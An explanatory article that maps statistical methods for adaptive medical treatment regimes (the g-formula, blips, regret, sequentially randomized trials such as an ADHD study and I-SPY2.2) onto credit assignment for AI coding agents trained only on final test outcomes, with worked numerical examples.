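# Adaptive treatment regime statistics and credit assignment in AI agents trained on final outcomes

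## The question that medicine and agent training share

Credit assignment means working out how much each decision in a sequence contributed to a result that arrives only at the end. Biostatisticians have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s, because doctors treat chronic illness through many linked choices and often learn late whether those choices worked. AI researchers now face the same problem with agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by acting, reading the response and acting again. Developers train many of these agents on a single number per attempt, based on whether the whole task succeeded or failed.

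Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. Too little leaves the patient at risk of thrombosis and too much at risk of haemorrhage, so the clinic keeps adjusting the dose. In *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Barrett, Henderson and Rosthøj (2013) analysed the records of 303 patients on this kind of therapy. At each of a patient's 14 visits, staff measured how fast the blood clotted and then raised, lowered or kept the dose. The outcome was one number per patient, the share of the follow-up period spent within a target range. A patient who spent half the time in range had some good dose changes and probably some bad ones, but that share doesn't show which were which.

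A coding agent's work has the same structure. The agent receives a description of a fault and a copy of the program. It searches the files, edits one, runs the program, reads an error message, edits again, and after fifty such actions declares the job finished. Hidden tests then run on the result and either pass or fail. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, describes coding attempts of tens to hundreds of tool calls. Its system copies the tests in after the agent stops and returns 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports a median of 150 steps per attempt before training and 98 after it on a benchmark of new software features.

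### One structure, two vocabularies

Each dose change and each command is a decision. A decision's history is everything recorded before it that the decision-maker could have used. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) defines a coding agent's history as the task description followed by every earlier action and its output. Between decisions, the patient or task is in an intermediate state that earlier decisions have shaped and that influences later ones. An agent sees only part of this state, because it knows the machine's files and running processes only through what its commands print.

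*Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) describes a treatment regime as a list of decision rules, one per time interval. Each rule maps the patient's history to the next treatment. In agent training, the counterpart is a policy, and the glossary in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* treats the two words as synonyms. One difference that matters for training is that the regimes biostatisticians study usually assign one treatment to each history, whereas a language model's policy gives every possible action a probability and samples one.

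| Term | In the clinic | In agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The dose set at a visit | The action taken at a turn, such as a command or an edit |
| History | All measurements so far and all earlier doses | The task description, all earlier actions and their outputs |
| Intermediate state | The patient's clotting time at a visit | The condition of the files and running programs |
| Rule for deciding | Treatment regime | Policy |
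| One complete sequence | A patient's course of treatment | A run (also "trajectory" or "rollout") |
| Final outcome, Y | Share of time in range, or survival | The result of the hidden tests |
| Effect of one decision | Blip: compared with a reference option | Advantage: compared with the policy's average action |

Both fields also need a way to describe the results of decisions that nobody made. A potential outcome is the result that would follow a given sequence of decisions, whether or not anyone made them. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, illustrate this with a small HIV study. A doctor decides whether to give antiretroviral drugs, later measures the patient's immune cells, decides again, and finally records whether the patient survived. Two yes-or-no decisions make four possible sequences, so each patient has four potential outcomes,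 Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0) and Y(1,1), and the doctor sees only one of them. The cell count also has potential values, since it may depend on the first treatment. An agent that makes fifty decisions with two options each has more than a quadrillion potential outcomes, and a single run reveals only one of them.

### How training on the outcome alone works

An outcome-only reward is a score computed only at the end of a run. To train on it, a developer sets the current model the same task several times. The runs differ because the model draws its actions at random. Golubev and colleagues sampled ten runs per task, and Mehta and colleagues eight. A program scores the end of each run, and the group's average score serves as a baseline. A run's credit is its score minus that baseline, often divided by the spread of scores in the group. Given the histories in which the agent took them, the training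 algorithm then makes the actions in above-average runs slightly more likely and those in below-average runs slightly less likely. Training repeats this process over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

Suppose three runs out of ten pass. The average score is 0.3, so before any scaling each passing run gets +0.7 and each failing run gets −0.3. One of the passing runs might contain a single edit that repaired the fault, forty harmless look-ups and a few mistakes that the agent later undid. All of these actions receive +0.7, because whole-run credit gives every action in a run the same score. It also penalizes correct actions in failing runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the example of one wrong tool call at turn 3, after which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. The score also doesn't show when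 the agent made progress, which *ProCredit* (2026) tries to fix by crediting progress to the turn where it occurs.

When every run in a group passes, or every run fails, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this happens to 43% of groups when a task has a 10% pass rate and each group has eight runs. Chang and colleagues discard such groups and sample more. Mehta and colleagues instead use fractional scores: a run that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, and a run that breaks something that used to work scores 0. Fewer runs then get the same score, but each run still gets only one number, which doesn't divide the credit among its actions.

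The method is crude, but it works. Golubev and colleagues started with a model that solved 20.5% of a standard set of software problems. After they trained it on test results plus a penalty for very long runs, it solved 39.0%. They still list credit assignment among the main unsolved difficulties, because spreading one estimate over thousands of preceding tokens (the word fragments the model writes) can make the updates noisy and inefficient.

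### An average effect, a best choice, a cause

People who ask whether a decision mattered may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

Researchers may want to know a decision's average effect. For patients whose blood has clotted too slowly at two consecutive visits, this could be how much their mean time in range would change if the clinic cut the dose for all of them instead of leaving it alone. The effect depends on the continuation policy, the rule that governs all later decisions, so this policy must be specified. For example, a new test that a coding agent writes at turn 20 has no benefit if the agent never runs it. With the continuation policy fixed, the average effect is the difference between two means of potential outcomes among cases that share a history.

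They may instead want the best decision at that point. An option that beats the reference may still be worse than another option. In *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Wang and Tom (2026) explain that an option with a negligible effect across all patients can still be right for some of them, which is a large part of the reason for tailoring treatment. They define the optimal regime as the one that would give the highest mean final outcome if the whole population followed it. Statisticians find it by working backwards from the last decision, because the value of an early choice depends on how well later choices build on it.

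The two aims lead to different measures of a decision. Murphy uses regret, the expected loss from making that decision instead of the best one, assuming the best decisions follow. James Robins, the physician and statistician behind much of this field, proposed the blip, which compares the decision with a fixed reference. According to Barrett and colleagues, clinicians can picture a reference treatment more easily than an unknown optimum, so they are more likely to specify a blip correctly, but deriving the best regime from blips can require difficult computation.

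The remaining question is whether a particular decision caused the outcome in a single case, such as whether the dose cut at visit six caused one patient's clot or whether action 17 made one agent run fail. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) gives the example of Ann, who took a medicine and is now healthy. Even a perfect randomized trial of the medicine does not in general establish whether she is healthy because she took it.

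Even a very large trial may not show what share of the recoveries among treated patients the medicine caused, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Suppose 60% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated patients do. In one population that fits these results, 40% recover either way, 20% recover only with treatment and 40% never recover, so the medicine caused one in three of the recoveries among the treated. In another, 60% recover only with treatment and 40% recover only without it, so the medicine caused all of them. Both populations would give the same trial results, and enrolling more patients would not help distinguish them.

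The trial does give a range for the probability that treatment caused a treated patient's recovery. The lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the recovery rate with treatment divided by the rate without it. The upper limit is the share of untreated patients who fail to recover divided by the share of treated patients who recover, capped at 1. For the figures above, the limits are one third and 1. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) derives both limits and concludes that they cannot be tightened without further information or assumptions. An extra assumption can reduce the range to a single value. If the medicine never prevents a recovery, the second population is impossible and the probability is exactly one third. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give general conditions of this kind. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* works out the limits for chains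 of intermediate variables between treatment and outcome, and finds that measuring these variables can narrow the range only modestly, even under ideal conditions.

Robins, who had co-founded an occupational health clinic at Yale, met this problem when he testified in workers' compensation cases. He was regularly asked whether it was "more probable than not" that workplace chemicals had caused a worker's illness or death. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, he took up biostatistics to find the answer and discovered that the mainstream literature excluded the question from formal discussion. In 1989 he and Sander Greenland proved that epidemiological data do not determine this probability, even without confounding, and derived the narrowest possible bounds on it. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) points out that a risk ratio above 2 puts the probability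 of causation above 50%, so in some cases the lower bound is enough to meet the legal standard.

Unlike a doctor, an engineer can restore the moment before action 17 and try something else, but the policy is random, so the outcome can vary between replays. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore treats the result of a changed step as a distribution of outcomes with a confidence interval. If 80 of 100 replays fail with the original action and 30 of 100 fail with an alternative, the replays measure the action's average effect at this history well, but they only bound the probability that it caused the original failure. Between 50 and 70 of the 80 failing continuations would have succeeded with the alternative, so that probability is between 62.5% and 87.5%. An engineer could narrow this range by reusing the same random numbers in both branches, but the answer would then depend on how the software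 turns those numbers into actions.

Researchers also try to find the step that made a particular run fail, mostly for debugging, a task called failure attribution. In *DeFA* (2026), a language model judges, for each suspect step, whether a correct alternative was feasible and whether it would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the count reported at step 19 is wrong. The method identifies step 16 as the cause, which matches the human annotation. If several steps in a run pass this test, the model has to choose the one that explains the failure most directly. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels of the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous.

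Training doesn't require that judgment. An update changes how often the agent will take an action whenever it meets a similar history, so the update should depend on whether the action raises the success rate on average after such histories. A correct action should become more likely even if the run failed through bad luck.

### Where the two lines of research came from

*A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (Robins, 1986) dealt with the average effects of exposure that continues for years. Poor health raises workers' risk of death and also tends to make them leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. The people with the longest exposure are therefore disproportionately those fit enough to stay. Adjusting for who left does not solve the problem, because earlier exposure may be why they left. Robins showed that standard analyses could understate the harm with or without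 the adjustment. When he reanalysed the records of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found higher mortality from lung cancer and from all causes, which the standard methods had failed to detect.

When a clinic cuts doses in response to bad readings, or an agent starts debugging because something has already gone wrong, the remedy will tend to appear alongside poor outcomes in the records. It can therefore look harmful even if it helps.

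Murphy's 2003 paper and a 2004 paper by Robins moved the field from estimating the effects of given treatments to finding the best regime, and Wang and Tom credit Murphy and Robins as its pioneers. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, already had its own work on credit assignment, but language models made the problem more urgent. A model that solves a mathematics problem writes one long answer, while an agent's run takes from 10 to more than 100 turns, with a response from the outside world after each, and routinely fills 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of them wholly or partly for agents.

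Zhang also adopts the conditions that biostatisticians attach to their estimates. Comparing actions in logged runs requires a record complete enough that, given the history, the choice of action is independent of the potential outcomes (sequential exchangeability). Each action must also have some chance of being chosen. Zhang constructs an example in which exchangeability fails. A hidden variable determines which action the agent takes, and every logged run succeeds. The log is equally consistent with the action raising the success rate by 50 percentage points and with the action lowering it by 50.

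## Theory: when final outcomes reveal the effect of a single decision

To find the effect of one choice from a log of finished runs, an analyst has to estimate how similar runs would have ended with a different choice. Robins's 1986 paper on workers' mortality gave a method for this, which statisticians call the g-formula. An example with two decisions shows how it works and why more familiar methods give wrong answers.

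### An example with known effects

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. It chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to read the surrounding code before editing (A0 = 1) or edit at once (A0 = 0). After the edit, the program either runs (the good state, L = 0) or crashes (the bad state, L = 1). Reading first cuts the probability of a crash from 0.6 to 0.2. The agent then uses a debugger (A1 = 1) with probability 0.8 after a crash and 0.2 otherwise. Finally, hidden tests pass (Y = 1) or fail (Y = 0). Without the debugger, the probability of success is 0.8 in the good state and 0.3 in the bad one, and the debugger adds 0.1 in either state. In a clinic, A0 could be an early drug, L a bad laboratory result and A1 a rescue drug.

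A thousand runs would on average look like this:

| First action | State after the edit | Second action | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read first | Good | Debugger | 80 | 72 | 0.9 |
| Read first | Good | No debugger | 320 | 256 | 0.8 |
| Read first | Bad | Debugger | 80 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Read first | Bad | No debugger | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Edit at once | Good | Debugger | 40 | 36 | 0.9 |
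| Edit at once | Good | No debugger | 160 | 128 | 0.8 |
| Edit at once | Bad | Debugger | 240 | 96 | 0.4 |
| Edit at once | Bad | No debugger | 60 | 18 | 0.3 |

### Three conditions

An analyst who has only this table can recover the true effects if three conditions hold: consistency, positivity and sequential exchangeability.

Consistency means that a run's recorded outcome is its potential outcome under the choices it contains. If A0 = a0 and A1 = a1, then Y = Y(a0,a1). Consistency fails if one label covers different actions, as when "used a debugger" sometimes means a careful session and sometimes a single failed command. A related assumption is that one case's choices don't affect another's outcome. Wang and Tom give vaccination as an exception, because one person's vaccine can protect other people. Agent runs could also break this assumption, for instance by writing to the same database.

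Positivity means that every option under comparison has a nonzero chance at every history that can occur. The example meets this condition because all eight rows contain runs. In HIV treatment, the condition can fail. Before 2016, according to the review *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies*, doctors started antiretroviral drugs only once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had fallen below a threshold. If every doctor had followed that rule exactly, the records would include no one who started early, and more such records wouldn't show whether starting early was better. Wang and Tom note that a statistical model can fill such gaps by extrapolation, but the answer then depends on the model. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2014) restricts the search for a best regime to "feasible"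 ones, whose treatment options all occur in the data at the relevant histories.

With two decisions, sequential exchangeability amounts to two statements:

- Y(a0,a1) is independent of A0.
- Among runs with A0 = a0 and the same state L, Y(a0,a1) is independent of A1.

Both statements are true in the example, because a coin flip settles the first choice and the second choice depends only on whether the program crashed. The second statement would be false if the agent also reacted to a warning message that predicted failure but was missing from the log. The analyst also has to condition on any information from before the first decision that affects both that decision and the outcome.

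Exchangeability is the hardest of the three to be sure of. Schulte and colleagues point out that it holds by design in a trial that randomizes patients at every decision, but observational records cannot confirm it. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook Robins co-wrote, explains that the data cannot distinguish a study with a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome from a study without one. Analysts can still calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away their result. The E-value measures this for single treatments, and *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends it to sequences of treatments.

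### Deriving the g-formula

The target is E[Y(a0,a1)], the success rate if every run took action a0 and then action a1. The derivation has four steps and uses Σₗ for a sum over the two states.

1. E[Y(a0,a1)] = E[Y(a0,a1) | A0 = a0], because the first choice is independent of the potential outcomes.
2. This equals Σₗ E[Y(a0,a1) | A0 = a0, L = l] × P(L = l | A0 = a0), which splits the average by state.
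3. This equals Σₗ E[Y(a0,a1) | A0 = a0, L = l, A1 = a1] × P(L = l | A0 = a0), because the second choice is independent of the potential outcomes among runs with the same first action and state. Positivity guarantees that there are runs to average over.
4. This equals Σₗ E[Y | A0 = a0, L = l, A1 = a1] × P(L = l | A0 = a0), by consistency.

The last line is the g-formula, and it contains only quantities from the table. If the agent read first and used the debugger in every run, the success rate would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.80. If it did neither in any run, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.50. The two actions together therefore raise the success rate by 0.30.

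This calculation weights each intermediate state by how often it occurs after the first action in question, whereas an ordinary adjusted average uses the state's frequency in the whole log. *Causal Inference* describes the calculation as a simulation that sets the first treatment, lets the intermediate state follow at its usual frequency after that treatment, sets the second treatment, and averages the outcomes. A longer sequence adds one set of weights per intermediate state, each conditional on everything before it. Real histories soon become too numerous to tabulate, so analysts estimate the averages and the weights with statistical models.

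### Why ordinary regression fails

The debugger raises the success rate by 0.10 in each state, but it appears to lower the rate by 0.19 in the simplest analysis, which compares runs that used it with runs that didn't. Debugger runs succeeded 236 times out of 440 (0.536), and the others 408 times out of 560 (0.729). The debugger runs did worse overall because 320 of the 440 had already crashed, compared with only 80 of the other 560.

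This is confounding by intermediate states, and it is common in medicine. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (Vansteelandt and Joffe, 2014) describes it in dialysis patients, who tend to be anaemic. Doctors treat the anaemia with erythropoietin, which stimulates red blood cell production, and give higher doses to patients with fewer red blood cells. Sicker patients die more often, and they also tend to be more anaemic, so they get more of the drug. The drug also raises the red blood cell level that determines the next dose.

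Comparing runs in the same state corrects the estimate for the debugger but gives the wrong answer for the first decision, whether to read the code. The debugger raises the success rate by 0.10 both among runs that crashed and among runs that didn't. Among runs that crashed and then used the debugger, the success rate is 0.4 whether or not the agent read the code first, and the other three combinations of state and second action show no difference either. Reading first helps only by preventing crashes, so a comparison within each state removes its whole benefit. A single regression on both actions and the state would therefore give an effect of 0.10 for the debugger and zero for reading.

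| Method | Effect of the debugger | Effect of reading first | Both actions compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | −0.19 | +0.176 | −0.01 |
| Comparison within each state | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| g-formula, with the other action fixed | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

In the raw data, runs that took both helpful actions succeeded slightly less often than runs that took neither (65.0% against 66.4%), although the true success rates are 80% and 50%.

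Adjustment can also create the appearance of an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose that half the tasks are hard, that the log doesn't record which, and that hard tasks succeed 0.2 less often in every state. An agent that edits at once crashes on 90% of hard tasks and 30% of easy ones, while an agent that reads first crashes on 40% of hard tasks and no easy ones. The overall crash rates are still 0.6 and 0.2. Among runs that crashed, the task was hard in 100% of those where the agent read first and 75% of those where it edited at once. Among runs that didn't crash, the shares are 37.5% for reading first and 12.5% for editing at once. Because the runs that read first include a larger share of hard tasks in each state, reading appears to reduce success by 0.05 within each state, although it is just as useful as before.

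L is a collider, a variable with two causes, which here are the first action and the task's difficulty. Comparing cases with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes even if they are otherwise unrelated. *Causal Inference* demonstrates this with an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV, in which neither of two rounds of treatment affects anyone's final health score. Doctors assign the second round more often to patients with low CD4 counts, and unmeasured immune damage lowers both the count and the score. Patients who got both rounds score 13.3 points lower than patients who got neither. Comparing patients with similar counts still leaves a gap of 8 points, because a low count despite treatment is a sign of severe damage. The g-formula correctly finds no effect, giving an average score of 60 whether everyone gets both rounds or no one gets either.

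Adjustment is not guaranteed to bring an estimate closer to the truth. In *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) constructed a cohort of 15,000 people and listed every potential outcome, so readers can check each estimate. Two exposures together reduce the risk of the outcome from 66% to 48%, but the raw comparison suggests that they raise it from 39% to 51%. Adjusting for the intermediate state by averaging over it at its overall frequency gives a risk of 59% with or without the exposures, which implies that they have no effect. The g-formula gives the correct risks of 66% and 48% exactly.

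More flexible regression and careful matching don't solve the problem, because they also compare cases with the same intermediate state. The g-formula avoids it by using that state to assess the later decision, then averaging over the states that the earlier decision produces. G-estimation avoids it by removing the later decision's effect from the outcome before assessing the earlier decision.

The analyst must also account for earlier decisions, not just the current state. Suppose agents that read first are also more likely to use the debugger, even in the same state. Among crashed runs, debugger use would then be associated with reading first, which is associated with hard tasks, so the debugger would look worse than it is. Conditioning on the first action removes this bias, but only if the log records that action correctly. *Causal Inference* shows that even random errors in the record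 of past treatment can make a later treatment appear to have an effect when it has none.

### The effect depends on what happens next

The table of methods gives two positive values for the effect of reading first, 0.176 and 0.20, and both are correct. The agent succeeded in 366 of the 500 runs where it read first and in 278 of the 500 where it did not, a difference of 0.176. Because a coin flip decided whether it read first, this is the true effect of reading when the agent then uses the debugger according to its usual rule. If the agent always or never used the debugger, the effect would be 0.20. The effect is smaller under the usual rule because the agent crashes more often when it edits at once, and so uses the debugger in 56% of runs instead of 32%. Using the debugger raises the chance of success by 0.10, so the extra 24 percentage points of use recover 0.024 of what the agent loses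 by not reading.

The effect of a decision is therefore defined only for a given continuation policy. Changing that policy can change the effect by much more than 0.024, because an early mistake matters less when the agent is good at recovering from it. Suppose the debugger added 0.4 after a crash and nothing otherwise. The effect of reading first would then be 0.20 if the agent never used the debugger, 0.072 under its usual rule, and 0.04 if it used the debugger after every crash.

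Researchers usually choose one of three continuation policies: a reference treatment, the current policy or the optimal policy.

When the reference treatment is no treatment, as it often is, the blip at a given visit compares stopping treatment just after that visit with stopping just before it. Vansteelandt and Joffe describe this as removing the treatments one at a time, starting with the last. The definition doesn't depend on how doctors in the study usually treat patients, so results are easier to compare across clinics. It also needs a weaker form of exchangeability. Wang and Tom explain that each choice only has to be independent of the outcome that would follow if all later treatment stayed at the reference level. But an agent often has no sensible reference action. If it did nothing after turn 20, almost every run would fail, and we would learn little about turn 20 from the comparison.

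With the current policy, the g-formula also averages over what the policy would choose in each state:

E[Y after a0] = Σₗ Σₐ₁ E[Y | A0 = a0, L = l, A1 = a1] × P(A1 = a1 | A0 = a0, L = l) × P(L = l | A0 = a0)

The right-hand side simplifies to E[Y | A0 = a0], the plain success rate of runs that began with a0. This is why the raw comparison was correct for reading first and wrong for the debugger. With this continuation, the analyst doesn't need to adjust for any later state or choice, and exchangeability and positivity have to hold only at the decision under study.

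Biostatisticians use similar continuations. The R package *gfoRmula* (2019) computes outcomes under rules that assign treatment with stated probabilities, and *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* (2021) finds that rules built from the treatment patterns in the data can help avoid violations of positivity. In agent training, the advantage and the policy gradient (the standard rule for updating a model from reward) both use the current policy as the continuation. The effect therefore changes whenever the policy does, so an estimate from an earlier model may be wrong for the current one.

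The optimal policy suits a doctor who wants to know which treatment to give now, assuming the best decisions later. Murphy's regret uses this continuation, as do a version of the blip that Robins proposed in 2004 and the Q-function, which Wang and Tom define as the expected outcome of a treatment followed by the best later ones. The course notes *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rules* show that this continuation also divides credit among decisions, because the expected outcome of any sequence equals the best achievable outcome minus a penalty for each suboptimal decision. In the original example, the best sequence succeeds 80% of the time. Failing to read first lowers this rate by 20 percentage points and failing to use the debugger lowers it by another 10, leaving the 50% success rate of runs that do neither. However, the analyst first has to work out the best later decisions, and any error there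 affects the estimates for earlier ones.

The choice of continuation can even determine whether the data are sufficient. *Causal Inference* gives the example of an unrecorded clinic visit that influenced both a patient's first treatment and the CD4 measurement that followed. If the measurement doesn't itself affect health, an analyst can still estimate what would happen under a fixed sequence of treatments, but not under a rule that bases the second treatment on the measurement, because the missing visit distorts the apparent effect of the first treatment on the measurement.

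For a small update to an agent, the current policy is the natural continuation, since nearly the same policy will make the later decisions. But this can hide the value of actions that depend on better behaviour later. Suppose that writing a new test raises the success rate by 0.10 if the agent runs the test and lowers it by 0.02 if it doesn't, because writing the test uses up turns. For an agent that runs 10% of its tests, writing one lowers the success rate by 0.008 on average, so training on accurate credit would lead it to write fewer. With the optimal continuation, the agent would run the test, so writing it would raise the success rate by 0.10. Under the current policy, writing tests raises the success rate only if the agent runs more than one in six of them.

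## Trials that randomize patients at every decision

If researchers randomize patients again whenever the treatment might change, sequential exchangeability and positivity hold by design, and they know every propensity because they chose it. A trial that randomizes at least some of its participants more than once is called a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART).

Most sequential multiple assignment randomized trials (SMARTs) have two stages. Researchers randomize everyone to a first treatment, wait some weeks, and use a fixed rule to sort participants into responders and non-responders. Durham, Battalahalli and colleagues (2025), in *Multilevel Primary Aim Analyses of Clustered SMARTs*, describe four common designs for the second stage. In probably the most common, responders continue their first treatment and only non-responders are randomized again. Two others randomize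 everyone again, either with separate options for responders or with the same options for all. The fourth randomizes again only those who didn't respond to one particular first treatment. SMARTs can also randomize organizations such as schools. Durham and colleagues analyse a trial that randomized 94 Michigan high schools to different kinds of support for delivering cognitive behavioural therapy, and nine weeks later randomized the schools that were making slow progress again.

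These randomizations create embedded regimes, which are the complete treatment rules that the trial can compare. Two first treatments and two options for non-responders make four regimes, such as "start with A, and add B if the response is poor". If responders also have two options, there are eight. In the four-regime design, a patient who responds to A has followed both regimes that start with A, because they differ only in the treatment for non-responders. As Wang, Cheng and Wahed (2025) explain in *Interim Analysis in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials for Survival Outcomes*, this sharing makes a SMART more efficient than a trial that assigns each patient to one of eight regimes at the outset, but the analysis must account for the overlap.

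### A trial of treatments for ADHD

Doctors have long disagreed about whether children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) should start with stimulant medication or behavioural therapy. The trial reported in *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD* (Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues, 2016) enrolled 152 children aged 5 to 12 and treated them for a school year. About half started with a low dose of methylphenidate during school hours. The others started with behavioural therapy, in which parents attended eight weekly training sessions and teachers sent home a daily report card so that parents could reward good behaviour.

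After eight weeks, and every month after that, parents and teachers rated whether the child needed more help. If two clinicians who didn't know the child's first treatment agreed that more was necessary, the researchers randomized the child again, either to get more of the first treatment or to add the other one. They made these decisions separately for home and school. The main outcome was the number of classroom rules the child broke per hour, which independent observers counted near the end of the year. Six children left the trial early, so the analysis covers 146.

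To compare the four embedded regimes, the researchers had to weight the children's outcomes. At school, about 48 of the 72 children who started with behavioural therapy (67%) needed more treatment. If these children were split evenly between the two second options, the data for "therapy, then add medication if necessary" would contain 24 non-responders and all 24 responders. But if every child followed this regime, two-thirds would be non-responders, so a simple average would give non-responders too little weight.

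The solution is to weight each child by 1 divided by the probability of their assigned treatments. A responder had a 1/2 chance of getting the first treatment, so their weight is 2. A non-responder was randomized twice, with a 1/2 chance each time, so their weight is 4. The weighted totals are 48 responders and 96 non-responders, which restores the correct proportions.

| First treatment | If the response is insufficient | Rule violations per hour (95% confidence interval) | Disciplinary events per year |
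|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural therapy | More behavioural therapy | 7.2 (5.8–9.0) | 2.6 |
| Behavioural therapy | Add medication | 9.3 (7.6–11.4) | 0.9 |
| Medication | More medication | 12.7 (9.0–18.0) | 1.9 |
| Medication | Add behavioural therapy | 14.3 (11.1–18.5) | 5.5 |

At the end of the year, children who had started with behavioural therapy broke fewer rules per hour than those who had started with medication (8.4 compared with 12.6). But more of them had needed more treatment at school (67% compared with 47%), so judging the first treatment by that measure alone would have favoured medication.

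Parents' attendance may explain the reversal. Among families who started with parent training, 69% attended an adequate number of sessions, compared with 11% of families who started with medication and were later assigned the training. In that second group, 60% attended no sessions. Pelham and colleagues suggest that parents who began with medication, which took little effort, may have been reluctant to take on a demanding treatment. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the trial did not randomize attendance and the second group includes only families whose child had responded poorly to medication.

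A later experiment by Pelham's team suggests another possible reason. According to FIU News' *Is medication the best first option for childhood ADHD?* (2026), the team started some children on behavioural therapy alone and others on therapy plus a low dose of medication. When the team withdrew the medication after a few weeks, the children who had taken it behaved worse. The researchers think the medication had given these children fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

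Separate single-stage trials could easily have missed the best regime. If one trial compared the two first treatments by how many children needed more help, medication would do better. A second trial might then recruit children who had responded poorly to medication, and compare a higher dose with added therapy. In Pelham and colleagues' data, the higher dose did slightly better (14.5 violations per hour against 17.1), although the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone following both results would choose medication followed by a higher dose, which led to 12.7 violations per hour, when another regime led to 7.2. Neither trial would have measured how the first treatment changes the benefit of the second.

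The size of the first treatment's effect also depends on the continuation policy. Starting with therapy instead of medication reduced violations by 7.1 per hour if non-responders then got therapy, but by only 3.4 (not statistically significant) if they got medication. The overall difference of 4.2 is for the trial's own continuation policy, which assigned non-responders' next treatment at random.

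The results were less clear on other measures. Parents' and teachers' ratings of ADHD symptoms hardly differed between the two initial treatments. Therapy followed by more therapy had the fewest rule violations, but therapy followed by medication had the fewest disciplinary events, and Pelham and colleagues judged it the best regime overall.

### Propensities that change during the trial

I-SPY2.2, a trial of pre-surgery drugs for high-risk breast cancer, changes its propensities as results arrive, whereas Pelham and colleagues kept theirs fixed. Norwood, Yau and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2.2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*. The trial first randomizes patients with the same tumour subtype among new drugs. After about 12 weeks, doctors use scans and a biopsy to predict whether the cancer has gone. Patients with a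 good prediction can proceed to surgery. The others are randomized again, among the best established drugs for their subtype, and receive standard chemotherapy if the prediction is still poor afterwards. Treatment counts as successful if no cancer remains at surgery.

Every week, an algorithm uses the results so far to calculate the probability that each first drug belongs to the best embedded regime. Drugs with a higher probability get a higher propensity. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with roughly the probability that it is the best. The designers can dampen the changes to keep the propensities closer to equal. They also started with a period of equal randomization, so that a few unusual early results couldn't commit the trial to a poor drug. In their simulations, they kept every propensity between 0.05 and 0.95 to preserve positivity.

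One simulated scenario has the same kind of reversal as the ADHD trial. Drug A clears the cancer in 30% of patients during the first stage, and drug B in 40%. But after A fails, the best second drug works in 60% of patients, while after B fails, no second drug works in more than 18%. The best regime that starts with A succeeds in 71.2% of patients, and the best that starts with B in 55.7%. An algorithm that compared the first drugs on first-stage results would assign more patients to B.

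Norwood and colleagues' algorithm evaluates whole regimes, but it still briefly made this mistake because first-stage results arrive first. The probability of assigning A fell below 0.5 after the initial period, then recovered as later results came in. With the most aggressive of the fixed settings, it averaged 0.81 by the end of a 200-patient trial. Under that setting, 38% of patients received treatment consistent with the best regime, compared with 24% under equal randomization. The overall success rate increased only from 59.0% to 61.8%, partly because the trial kept testing every regime.

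Changing the propensities also makes the results harder to analyse. If a drug's early results are poor by chance, the algorithm assigns it fewer patients, so there are fewer later results to correct the low estimate. Simple averages therefore tend to be too low. Norwood and colleagues found that a weighted average designed for adaptive trials had the least bias overall.

Agent training shifts action probabilities in a similar way, but the basic update sets no lower limit on them, so an agent can almost stop trying an action that failed a few times by chance.

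### How many participants later decisions require

In *Simulation-Based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*, Petrakos, Moodie and colleagues (2026) estimated how many people a SMART needs to compare two embedded regimes that start with different treatments. Their data came from a pilot trial of self-management support for 48 cancer patients, in which only non-responders entered the second randomization. They compared estimates from a standard sample-size calculator with estimates from simulations of the full trial, both allowing for dropout. The effect size is the difference between the regimes' mean outcomes, in standard deviations, and power is the chance that the trial detects a difference of that size.

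| Effect size | Power | Calculator | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 1,232 | 1,300–1,400 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 1,648 | 1,800–1,900 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 201 | 300–400 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 267 | 400–500 |

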